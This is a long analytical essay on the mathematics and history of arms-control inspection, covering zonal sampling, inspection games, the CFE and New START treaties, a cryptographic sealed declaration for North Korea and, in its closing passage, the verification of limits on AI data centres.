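The Inspection Study Group called zonal inspection a form of sampling but did not work out what a sample of zones would find. The mathematics was available, and Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a Columbia University study, already included a paper by Herbert Solomon on sampling. Calculating what a sample of zones would find supports the Joint Chiefs' doubts about one kind of cheating and the study group's optimism about another.

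### Widespread and concentrated cheating

Suppose a state has hidden illegal missiles in five of its 20 zones. Inspectors pick two zones at random and search them perfectly, so they miss the missiles only if both zones are clean. The first zone has a 15/20 chance of being clean. If it is, the second has a 14/19 chance. Multiplying the two gives a 55 per cent chance of finding nothing, which leaves a 45 per cent chance of detection.

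In general, if a state has N zones, v of them contain violations and inspectors open n, the detection probability is

1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that avoid every bad zone. In the example, 105 of the 190 possible pairs do so.

Under the earlier schedule, inspectors in a state with 20 zones would have opened a total of two, four and six zones by the end of successive years of Stage I, and 13 by the end of Stage II.

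| Zones with violations | 2 opened | 4 opened | 6 opened | 13 opened | Average number opened to reach the first violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 65% | 10.5 |
| 2 | 19% | 37% | 52% | 89% | 7 |
| 5 | 45% | 72% | 87% | over 99% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 76% | 96% | 99% | 100% | 1.9 |

The last column is (N + 1)/(v + 1). On average, a state cheating in ten zones would be caught in the first year, one cheating in five zones in the second, and one that kept everything in a single zone in about the fifth. For the single-zone state, the chance of having been caught by any point equals the coverage, the share of zones that inspectors have opened.

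How widely a state has to spread a violation depends on the type of violation. A secret missile programme is hard to fit into one zone. Melman cited figures of 20,000 to 30,000 parts for a large ballistic missile, and estimated that building 200 to 400 of them would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years. If the suppliers were in ten zones and inspectors could recognise what they were making, the inspectors would probably detect the programme within the first year.

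Sampling zones is a slower way to find a stock of finished missiles hidden before the treaty, because the stock can sit in one place. Melman asked three teams of technically trained people to devise ways of beating inspection. One team concluded that hiding arms while disarmament was getting under way was most likely to succeed, and Melman agreed. Zonal inspection would therefore have been slowest to detect the kind of cheating he thought most likely to work.

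Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, had been more hopeful about sampling in the 1960 arms control issue of Daedalus. He argued that inspectors needed to find only one or a few of many hidden missiles, which made a large secret force very risky to keep. In the same article he described Sohn's territorial plan by name, with the inspecting authority choosing each area unpredictably.

His argument is right if the missiles are scattered among many small places and inspectors sample those places. It is much weaker for zones twice the size of France, since a state could put any plausible secret force in a single zone.

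A later American study shows how much the size of the sampling unit matters. In *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, Berinati and Henry (1980) considered MX intercontinental missiles, which the Pentagon planned to hide among a much larger number of shelters. They assumed 4,000 shelters and 200 permitted missiles. In one scheme, the owner would set aside the 200 shelters it admitted were occupied, without revealing their locations, and inspectors would open a random sample of the 3,800 that should be empty.

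If the owner has hidden 200 extra missiles, one to a shelter, the formula gives a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one after 20 inspections and over 99 per cent after 100. If it has hidden only 20, the chances are 10 and 41 per cent. Berinati and Henry thought the results for large-scale cheating surprisingly good, but warned that the chance of detecting small-scale cheating might be unacceptably low even with 100 inspections.

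Opening 100 of 3,800 shelters, less than 3 per cent, would almost certainly expose a doubling of the force. Opening 10 per cent of the zones might give only a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, because 200 missiles need 200 shelters but could all be hidden in one zone.

Drawing smaller zones does not solve this. If inspectors open ten of 100 zones, they still have a 10 per cent chance of finding a stock hidden in one zone. If the state hides stocks in five zones, the chance of finding at least one is 42 per cent, slightly less than the 45 per cent with 20 zones. Smaller zones help only if the new boundaries split the violation across more zones. If a quarter of the 100 zones contain violations, opening ten detects cheating with 95 per cent probability.

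### Searches that miss things

These figures assume that inspectors find any violation in a zone they search, but they might miss one in a zone of more than a million square kilometres. Suppose they find a violation only half the time when they search a zone that contains one.

| Zones with violations | 2 opened, perfect search | 2 opened, search works half the time | 6 opened, perfect search | 6 opened, search works half the time |
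|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 45% | 24% | 87% | 57% |
| 10 | 76% | 44% | 99% | 84% |

Poor searching halves the chance of detecting cheating when violations are concentrated, but reduces it less when they are widespread, because inspectors who miss one violation may find another.

The same logic applies inside a zone. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of finding any given missile, and the state has hidden 30 missiles separately, the chance of finding at least one is 79 per cent. If all 30 are in the same disused mine, the chance is only 5 per cent. A careful cheater would therefore use one site in one zone, at the risk of losing the whole stock at once.

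The American rule that zones stay open would have helped, because inspectors could search them again. If they opened two zones a year and searched every open zone annually, their chance of finding a stock in one zone by the end of Stage I would rise from 15 to 21 per cent. This assumes that the searches are independent, which is optimistic, because inspectors who missed a stock hidden in a mine one year could easily miss it again the next.

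Inspectors can also report a violation where there is none. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed violation an error of the second kind. Suppose inspectors wrongly report a violation in 5 per cent of the clean zones they search. After six zones, an honest state has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. That is close to the 30 per cent chance that a perfect search would have caught a cheater with a single bad zone. Governments would have needed a way to settle such reports before treating one as grounds for leaving the treaty.

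An inspectorate with limited staff must choose between searching a few zones well and searching many badly. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses a similar choice about how to divide inspectors between two parties. The inspectorate should spread its effort if each extra inspector adds less than the one before, but concentrate on one party chosen at random if each adds more. Searching a zone probably has diminishing returns, but sealing one does not, since a boundary with half its roads unguarded is of little use. This favours opening only as many zones as the inspectorate can seal.

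### Weapons that move

Suppose a state keeps its secret stock in one zone and can move it unseen between closed zones before each choice. Inspectors open two more zones at the start of each of three years. The chance that the stock escapes detection is 18/20 in the first year, 16/18 in the second and 14/16 in the third. Their product is 14/20, so the detection probability is still 30 per cent. The state gains nothing by moving the stock because it does not know which zones will be chosen next. In practice, an observation post could also notice any move.

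Moving missiles is more useful to a state that has hidden them in many zones. If it starts with missiles in five zones, escapes detection in the first year and then moves them all into one closed zone, its total risk of detection over three years falls from 87 to 57 per cent.

Detection is much less likely if weapons can leave a zone after the inspectors announce that they have chosen it. If a stock in a chosen zone escapes nine times out of ten, the chance of detection in the first year falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. As escape becomes certain, the chance falls to zero however many zones the inspectors open, as long as some zone remains closed. The chance of detection should be calculated for the best hiding place rather than the average one.

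Weapons already in transit can leave a zone the fastest. Melman describes how Weimar Germany evaded Allied inspection partly by keeping a "floating inventory" of packaged weapons moving through the freight system from one shipping point to another. A large missile is harder to disguise than a crate of rifles, but even the American army's 63-foot Redstone travelled by road in two sections, the longer of them 34 feet.

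The American outline kept zones open to inspectors after the first inspection. If inspected zones had closed for good, a state whose hidden stock escaped the first inspection could have moved it into one of them, and its total risk of being caught would have stayed at 10 per cent for the rest of the treaty.

A milder rule would let zones close but put them back into the draw. Inspectors would then have a 10 per cent chance each year of drawing the zone that held the stock, whether or not the stock moved. Over three years, their chance of drawing it at least once would be 27 per cent, slightly below the 30 per cent they would have if they opened two new zones a year and kept them all open. Over ten years it would be 65 per cent, whereas keeping the zones open would cover the whole country.

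### Cheaters who know the sampling plan

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists, warned in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that arms inspection differs from testing a sample of light bulbs in a factory. Factory managers assume that the choice of which bulbs to test does not affect the bulbs. In a passage that Finkelstein quotes, Schelling and Halperin wrote that the activities under arms inspection "may adapt themselves to the sampling procedure". If inspectors have a fixed number of visits for the year and use them all, a state can safely violate the agreement until the next year begins. It may also create suspicious evidence to make inspectors waste their visits.

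A state hiding a stock does best to put it all in one zone, and the inspectors do best to choose zones with equal probability. If they open two of 20 zones, the zones' chances of being chosen must average 10 per cent, and the state will hide its stock in any zone whose chance is lower. The 10 per cent in the first table is therefore the most that inspectors can guarantee without other information.

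Some sampling plans make it harder for a cheater to decide where to hide illegal missiles. Berinati and Henry examined one in which inspectors open one shelter in each of several groups of 20, then open 11 more in any group where they find a missile. The cheater should pack its illegal missiles into as few groups as possible if the plan averages fewer than 70 inspections, but put only one in each group if it averages more than 79.

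The mathematical theory of such contests began during the Geneva talks. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, studied an inspector with a fixed number of inspections and an opponent who might tamper with whatever the inspector was sampling. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the field to this memorandum and to work that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1963. Kuhn had taken part in a May 1960 conference on draft papers by Sohn, Schelling, Wiesner and others, so at least one person who could have done the study group's calculation was already involved in arms control discussions.

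*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, gives a simple form of Dresher's game. In the smallest interesting case, an inspector can make one inspection, in either of two years. A state may commit one brief violation, such as a forbidden test that leaves no trace, and it sees whether the inspector has used the inspection. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, 0 for missing one and ½ if the state complies throughout. The state tries to minimize this score.

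| | State violates in year one | State waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in year one | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | ½ |

The top-right entry is 0 because a state that waits and sees the inspector use the only inspection can violate freely in year two. The ½ is there because a state that sees the inspector save the inspection knows it is coming and complies.

Suppose the inspector inspects in year one with probability x. The average score is x if the state violates at once and (1 − x)/2 if it waits. The inspector gets the highest average score it can guarantee by making these equal, which gives x = 1/3. The state should also violate in year one with probability 1/3. If both play this way, the probability is 1/9 that the inspector catches a violation, 4/9 that it misses one, and 4/9 that the state complies.

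The inspector inspects in year one only a third of the time, rather than half, because an inspection restrains the state only until it is used.

Michael Maschler found in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing the probability of an inspection in advance. In this example, the inspector would publicly commit to inspecting in year one with a probability slightly above 1/3. The state then does better to comply in the first year and violate in the second only if the inspection has been used, so the chance of a violation falls from 5/9 to about 1/3. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that in longer games, too, a state facing such a commitment acts legally as long as any inspections remain. The inspector has to reveal the probabilities but keep the actual dates secret.

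Von Stengel also allowed for several violations and found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best plan does not depend on how many have already succeeded, which the inspector would not know.

Zonal inspection resembles Dresher's game only in part. Once inspectors had opened their two zones for the year, a state could have carried out a forbidden test in any of the other 18 without fear of a visit. A missile hidden in one of those 18 would still have been somewhere in the country when the next zones were chosen. The scheme was therefore better suited to finding stocks than brief activities. Spreading the choices through the year, instead of making them all at once, could have made it better at detecting brief activities.

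### How large a penalty deters

A low chance of detection may still be enough if the consequences are bad. Let p be the detection probability, G what a state gains over compliance if it cheats successfully, and P what it loses if inspectors catch it. Cheating is a bad bet when

p × P > (1 − p) × G

so the penalty has to be more than (1 − p)/p times the gain. At p = 0.1 that is nine times the gain. If inspectors search so poorly that p is only 0.05, it is 19 times.

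The required penalty falls as inspectors open more zones, but the gain from cheating probably rises, because a secret missile is worth more when the other side has fewer. A rough assumption is that the gain is inversely proportional to the number of missiles the rival still has. The table shows the penalty needed to deter a state that hides everything in one zone, as a multiple of the initial gain from cheating.

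| Share of weapons cut and zones opened | Penalty needed if the gain stays constant | Penalty needed if the gain rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 65% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If x is the share of weapons cut and zones opened, the last column is 1/x. The required penalty falls throughout, even though the gain from cheating grows. This gives some support to opening zones at the same rate as weapons are cut. But if a few hidden missiles became decisive once the rival had very few, the gain would rise faster, and the share of zones opened would have to exceed the share of weapons cut.

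Probably no one could have imposed a penalty nine times the gain in the first year. Nobody could in practice have punished the Soviet Union or the United States, as Wainhouse and colleagues pointed out, so the main penalty would have been the end of the treaty and a rival that started arming again. That would have been severe for a state that valued the treaty highly, but not for one that had signed it in order to cheat. But the gain from a secret stock would also have been small in the first year, when the rival still had 900 of its 1,000 missiles, and a cautious government might not have thought it worth even a one-in-ten risk of exposure.

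### Random choice and intelligence

Inspectors with good information can do better than random selection. Suppose satellite photographs suggest a 50 per cent chance that the hidden stock is in a particular zone. If the inspectors open that zone and another picked at random, they have a 53 per cent chance of detecting the stock, compared with 10 per cent if they pick both zones at random.

A state that knows what satellites look for could put up fences and guard posts in a zone without missiles and keep its missiles in a zone that looks quiet, as Schelling and Halperin's warning about false evidence implies. Inspectors who chose both zones on suspicion would then find nothing. If they picked one at random, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding the missiles.

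Mixing random choice with intelligence therefore seems best. It gives up half of the guaranteed 10 per cent but makes a large gain possible, and it improves on random choice alone whenever the suspicious zone is more likely than an average zone to contain the stock. The balance should shift towards random choice if false clues are cheap and towards intelligence if they are expensive. An empty guard post costs very little, while a convincing imitation of a missile base, with rail traffic and housing, costs a good deal more.

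Random choice can also make inspections less disruptive for the state. Lu and Teichmann say the scheme for industrial plants in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* disturbs a plant less and, because its inspections are unpredictable and more intensive, is more effective. Choosing zones by lottery would also have answered any Soviet fear that the Americans would pick the most valuable targets.

### What a clean sample says about closed zones

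If inspectors choose zones at random and find them clean, they at first learn only a little about the zones they have not opened. The table gives the largest number of bad zones that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of finding every inspected zone clean, assuming that the searches are perfect and nothing has moved.

| Zones opened, all clean | Bad zones that could remain |
|---|---|
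| 2 of 20 | 15 |
| 4 of 20 | 9 |
| 6 of 20 | 6 |
| 13 of 20 | 2 |

After a year of clean inspections, the United States could not have ruled out, at the usual statistical standard, that the Soviet Union was cheating in three-quarters of its zones. If inspections stayed clean through the end of Stage I, it could have ruled out cheating in more than six zones.

Suspicion of a single hidden stock would have fallen even more slowly. A government that began by thinking such a stock as likely as not should still put the chance at 47 per cent after two clean zones, 41 per cent after six and 26 per cent after 13. These figures hold only for zones chosen at random. If intelligence picked the zones, a clean result would show that the intelligence was wrong about those places but would be weaker evidence about the others.

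The same limits apply to the totals that each state would have declared for its zones. Suppose a state declared 50 missiles in every zone but had 300 more that it did not declare. If it had spread them evenly, with 15 in each zone, inspectors who searched well would discover the lie in the first zone they opened. If it had put all 300 in one zone, they would have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it in the first year.

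There was also no reliable way to check the national total from records. For Melman's study, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein tried to estimate the past output of a factory in the American Midwest from the inputs it had used. The likely error was too large for the method to verify a declared stockpile. Melman also pointed out that a government could forge production records and serial numbers.

Berinati and Henry examined a scheme that would have made the declarations themselves easier to test. A neutral party would sort the 4,000 MX shelters at random into 200 sets of 20, and the owner would then state how many missiles each set contained. With 200 missiles, about 71 sets should contain none. An owner with 120 illegal missiles could cut its risk of being caught in 20 inspections from 48 to about 30 per cent by declaring only 52 empty sets and more sets with one missile. But an honest owner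 would almost never get so few empty sets by chance, so the false declaration would look suspicious before anyone opened a shelter.

The American zones offered no such test, because each state would have drawn its own boundaries and decided where to keep its weapons. If a state had left 300 missiles out of both its national inventory and its zone totals, the figures would still have agreed. Inspectors could have exposed the omission only by opening a zone that held some of the missiles.

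## Inspection quotas and sealed declarations in later arms control

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons without inspectors by restricting things that satellites could count. The SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 mainly limited launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, which the Inspection Study Group had judged easier to count than missiles. Spare missiles in storage did not count against the main limits, so neither side had to search for them.

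Diplomats called satellites and similar tools "national technical means". In *Verification* (1990), the Soviet foreign ministry officials Kokeyev and Androsov described them as the only feasible form of verification in that period. States could make these tools more effective by agreeing not to interfere with them or hide weapons from them, exchanging figures, and announcing missile tests in advance. But not every state had satellites, and even the best satellites could not settle every dispute about compliance.

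### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Kokeyev and Androsov attributed the earlier Soviet refusal mostly to military weakness. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side could photograph the other from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because the United States then had enough weapons for a disarming first strike and could have used the locations of Soviet strategic sites to aim them more accurately. This Soviet explanation supports the objection that exposing sites does most harm to the side with fewer weapons.

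The two officials also criticized their own government. The Soviet Union had reached strategic parity by about 1970, and they called its continued resistance to inspection an anachronism that made others doubt its sincerity. They thought the powers could have agreed on better verification in the 1970s, and cited as evidence the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which provided for access to explosion sites but was still unratified when they wrote.

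Parity cannot be the whole explanation, because Moscow kept its old position for another 15 years, until after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In January 1986 the Soviet government proposed eliminating nuclear weapons, with verification by satellite and on-site inspection, and later that year it agreed in Stockholm to inspections of military activities in Europe. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the United Nations that common sense could be stronger than "mystical fear before the wide open door of a nuclear arsenal".

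Finkelstein's view that secrecy was essential to governing communist states helps explain the delay. Soviet leaders accepted foreign inspectors at about the time they decided to make their country more open. Kokeyev and Androsov were defending official policy, so their account of its motives needs some caution, but the inspections did take place. By 1990 both writers were complaining that some governments that had once insisted on-site inspection was necessary now wanted to exempt certain areas from it.

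The first big result was the 1987 treaty in which the two powers gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missile sites and accepted up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Inspectors were again sampling, but they now chose from a list of sites instead of a map of zones.

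### Quotas for tanks and aircraft in Europe

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact applied the same method to much larger forces in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE treaty, which they signed on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each state told the others where it kept these weapons and how many were at each place.

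The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* set a state's quota of visits as a percentage of its "objects of verification". These were mostly brigades, regiments, air wings and independent battalions, along with storage sites, repair units, training establishments and airfields. The table shows the visits that a state with 100 objects had to accept. The last column gives the chance that inspectors would visit at least one of five units holding more weapons than the state had declared, if they chose at random and used the whole quota on listed units.

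| Period | Quota | Visits | Chance of visiting one of five false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 20 | 68% |
| Each of the next three years, during the cuts | 10% | 10 | 42% |
| 120 days after the cuts | 20% | 20 | 68% |
| Every later year | 15% | 15 | 56% |

The CFE treaty's inspection schedule reversed that of the zonal plan, in which access would have grown as weapons were eliminated. Inspection was heaviest just before the main cuts, to check the starting figures, and just after them, to check what remained. Moscow had therefore agreed from the beginning to the international inspection of retained armaments that Zorin had called legalised espionage.

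Sites also closed again after a visit, while the American zones stayed open. A state that falsified the figures for one unit in 100 would face a 15 per cent risk of detection each year, or 56 per cent over five years.

Inspectors had to give at least 36 hours' notice of their arrival in the country, but they did not have to say which site they wanted to see. They named it between one and 16 hours after arriving. The host could not refuse, and had nine hours to get them there, or 15 if the terrain was difficult. A team of up to nine people could stay for 48 hours.

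Nine hours was enough time for the host to drive tanks out of a base. It gained nothing by removing declared tanks, because it had to explain any shortage and say where the missing weapons were. If more than 15 per cent of the declared number were absent, the team could inspect them at their temporary location. But the host could remove undeclared tanks and leave exactly the declared number behind. In 1962 the Inspection Study Group had worried that weapons could be moved out of a zone in the same way.

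The negotiators used the size of the weapons to limit how much inspectors saw. Escorts could keep inspectors out of any building or room whose doors were all two metres wide or less, since a tank would not fit through them. Escorts could also shroud sensitive equipment, but they had to declare whether a treaty-limited weapon was underneath. Limits based on size would not work for nuclear warheads, which fit through an ordinary door.

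The inspectors were nationals of the inspecting state or of other parties to the treaty, and they worked under the inspecting state's control. The Joint Chiefs had asked for almost exactly this in 1962: a team loyal to the side requesting the inspection. The host could strike any inspector from the other side's list but could not choose a replacement. No state could use more than half of another's quota in a year.

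### Looking outside the list

Inspectors who visit only listed sites cannot find a tank regiment that a state has left off the list. The CFE treaty therefore allowed challenge inspections, in which a team could choose any area of up to 65 square kilometres and ask to search it. These inspections counted against the same quota as the other visits. In the treaty's later years, a state with 100 objects of verification might have had to receive three challenge inspections a year.

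Three such areas cover 195 square kilometres, or about one part in 2,800 of France. Random searches on that scale would almost never find anything, so challenge inspections were useful mainly to a government that already had satellite photographs or other evidence of something suspicious. Even then, the host had the right to refuse the inspectors entry and two hours to decide. The much more ambitious American clause of 1962 would have given inspectors free access throughout every open zone.

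States gave up more secrets under the CFE treaty than they would have under the zonal plan, because they disclosed the positions of their declared forces at the start. They apparently found this tolerable for tanks in peacetime, when the Cold War was ending and satellites had already photographed most of the bases.

Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and announced in 2015 that it would stop attending the treaty's consultative group, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). It withdrew completely on 7 November 2023. The same day, Sullivan announced that the United States would suspend its own obligations from 7 December (*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, 2023). NATO's members also planned to suspend the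 treaty, because they would not keep complying while Russia did not.

### Eighteen visits a year under New START

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), the two countries kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons the treaty covered. They also gave every long-range missile and heavy bomber its own identifying number. Sohn had proposed permanent numbers in November 1962, but in his plan inspectors would have marked the weapons, rather than the countries themselves.

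Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at places that held only non-deployed systems. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. As in the American clause of 1962, the hosts had to commit to their figures before they knew which one the inspectors would check.

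The earlier START I had allowed 28 inspections a year, so critics could say verification had weakened. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answered that inspectors now had only 35 Russian sites to cover, compared with 70 across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It quoted Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility".

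That is true only if each visit to a deployed base counts as two. Eighteen visits to 35 sites is about 0.51 a site, less than a third more than the 0.40 under START I. But the double counting has some justification. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each of the ten visits to deployed bases combined a warhead count with an update of the base's other data, which had previously taken two inspections. Counted that way, there were 28 inspections for 35 sites, or 0.80 a site, double the START I rate.

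If inspectors never visited the same site twice in a year, they could see about half of Russia's listed sites. This was far more than the tenth of the country they would have seen in the first year of the zonal plan, but they did not search the land between the sites.

### Keeping the limits without inspectors

American and Russian inspectors stopped their visits during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, reports that the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022 and that Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits but stopped supplying data, and the United States took countermeasures.

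The loss of inspections soon made warhead limits harder to verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads "by a small number during portions of 2024". Satellites can show that a silo exists, but not how many warheads its missile carries. The SALT negotiators had avoided this problem by limiting launchers. New START also limited warheads, which only inspectors could count directly.

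In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

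An informal arrangement of this kind could still have been useful, because a large build-up needs new silos, submarines or bombers, which satellites would probably have detected. But it would have been a poor way to verify the warhead limit, since either side could have added warheads to its existing missiles without any change visible from above.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised further dialogue but set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). When a journalist asked whether he would propose inspections in all three countries, Trump said he thought that would be fine, according to Kolinichenko's report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, *Трамп допустил проведение инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США,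 Китае и России* (2026). Trump did not say what inspectors would see or when.

### A sealed list for North Korea

Later treaties limited access with quotas instead of zones, but they exposed states more at the start, because each state handed over a full list of its sites. This would be hard for North Korea to accept, because a list of its nuclear sites would give the United States a map of targets that it would still have if talks collapsed. Without a list, though, the United States would not know what North Korea was promising to give up.

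In 2005 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences suggested that cryptography might help with such problems. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a method in which North Korea would write a complete list, publish a short code computed from it, and reveal the entries one at a time. The code would show whether each entry was in the original list. AI researchers have proposed similar commitments for computer chips.

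The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string. Nobody should be able to work backwards from the string to the text, or find two texts that produce the same string. If a state publishes the string today and the text next year, anyone can rerun the procedure to confirm that the text has not changed.

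One hash of the whole list would be of limited use, because checking it would mean revealing everything together. Philippe and colleagues therefore arranged the entries in a tree. With four sites, it works like this:

1. The state computes a code for each site. Call these codes A, B, C and D.
2. It joins A to B and hashes the result to get AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD.
3. It joins AB to CD and hashes them to get a single top code, which it publishes.
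4. To reveal the fourth site, it hands over that site's entry together with C and AB.
5. The other side hashes the entry to get D, combines it with C to get CD, and combines that with AB. If the result matches the published top code, the entry was in the original list.

The other side learns nothing about the first three sites, because C and AB are only codes.

For North Korea, the bottom of the tree would have a place, or leaf, for every point on a grid covering six degrees of latitude and seven of longitude. The points are one minute apart, or roughly a mile, which gives 360 × 420 = 151,200 points. Each point has an 18-digit binary address that gives the path to its leaf, so proving one entry in the full tree requires handing over 18 other codes.

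Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 of these points to have a site. The others would each hold a sealed statement that nothing was there. An outsider could not tell from the codes how many sites existed, and the state could later prove whether a particular point was on the list.

The state adds a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Without this number, a rival could hash "no site here" and look for a match to guess what an entry contained. The state also includes a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that it prepared the entry after receiving that number.

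Each entry can also have an inner seal. The state might first reveal only that a point is a storage site, then, shortly before an inspection, reveal how many warheads and missiles and how much uranium and plutonium are there.

The seal depends on the hash function. If North Korea could find two lists with the same code, it could switch between them, and if the United States could work backwards from the codes, it could read the list. Researchers have broken older functions, including SHA-1, for which they produced two different documents with the same code, years after experts first expected it. In 2018 nobody had worked backwards from a code under any function recommended by the American standards agency. Philippe and colleagues suggested combining several functions, perhaps one chosen by each side, so that the seal would hold as long as any one of them did. The parties could also reseal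 the list if doubts arose.

### Early totals and late changes

The escrow would have removed a weakness of the American plan of 1962, which called for revealing the weapons totals for every zone at the start. A sealed list would have kept each zone's totals secret until its turn for inspection.

The American plan also let a state write its list of exact locations after it knew which zone inspectors had chosen. Suppose a state had 60 missiles in a zone but declared only 50. Once inspectors chose that zone, the state could list the 50 missiles they were most likely to find and try to hide the other 10. With a sealed list, the state would have to decide which 10 to leave out before it knew where inspectors were going or what they knew.

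If North Korea published only the top code, however, the United States would not know whether it had 20 warheads or 60, and so could not judge what destroying five was worth. The two governments might still have to agree on a public total before bargaining over cuts, even if the locations stayed secret.

### Missing sites, moved weapons and the order of inspection

Inspectors can use a seal to confirm that a list has not changed, but not that it was complete. If North Korea had 150 sites and listed 140, inspectors could visit all 140, find every entry correct and learn nothing about the other ten.

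Philippe and colleagues would use intelligence to check for sites missing from North Korea's list. If the United States suspected a site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the site was on the list. Inspectors would wait for a listed site's turn but make a special visit to an unlisted one. North Korea would therefore take a risk by leaving out any site that American satellites might notice.

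The parties would have to limit these questions. Each time North Korea proved that a suspected point was on its list, it would confirm a target, and with enough questions the United States could reconstruct the map. By asking, the United States would also reveal to North Korea what its satellites had spotted.

Inspectors could also borrow from the zonal plan by choosing a piece of territory at random, having the state unseal every point in it, including the empty ones, and then searching the whole area. They would be unlikely to find much. If they searched 1 per cent of the points in the country, scattered at random, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of reaching at least one of ten omitted sites, and only a 1 per cent chance if there was just one.

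Weapons can also move after the state has sealed the list. If a state declares 10 warheads at a store that holds 15, it can take five away before inspectors arrive and bring them back later. Philippe and colleagues assumed that North Korea would agree to freeze its weapons in place and that satellites could watch for traffic between sites. Satellite monitoring would probably work better for large missiles than for warheads, which fit in a van. Inspectors could also tag everything they counted. Tags would not help them find hidden warheads, but any untagged warhead they found later would be evidence of cheating.

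The hardest matter to negotiate might be who chooses the order of inspection. Philippe and colleagues said that the United States would gain more confidence from a random choice, but that North Korea might prefer to begin with sites already known or less sensitive. Suppose ten of 150 entries are false. Inspectors who visit 15 sites at random have a 66 per cent chance of reaching at least one false entry. If the state chooses the order, it can leave those ten until last, and inspectors will find nothing wrong in the first 140 visits.

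A compromise would be to let North Korea name the first few sites, as a sign of good faith, and draw the rest by lot. The early visits would then be weak evidence about the remaining list, but they would give both sides practice with inspections.

The talks with North Korea broke down in 2019 before the two sides had agreed on a declaration. China could have a similar use for the method. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to an Associated Press report in Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Each site that China disclosed would so expose a larger share of its deterrent, as it would have for the Soviet Union in 1962. A sealed list could postpone that exposure while committing China to a full account of its forces. It would not give Beijing a reason to accept limits,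 and the report suggests that China has less motivation to accept them because its arsenal is so small.

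## Sampling inspections of AI data centres, 2023–2026

An agreement to limit AI would leave almost all of the relevant equipment in use, because companies train AI models and run them for customers on the same kinds of specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. A state that promised not to train a more powerful model would go on using its chips. In the terms of the 1962 plan, these chips would all be retained armaments, and inspectors would verify very little by watching the state destroy a few of them.

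Satellites would also help less than they did with missile silos, because they can show a data centre and its cooling plant but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think governments might want limits on AI because advanced systems could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. But a state would hesitate to hold back alone, since a rival that cheated could pull ahead.

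Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements. Four would cap the number of arithmetic operations anyone could use to train a model, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100s, chips made by the American company NVIDIA. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about a month, and 100,000 would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁷.

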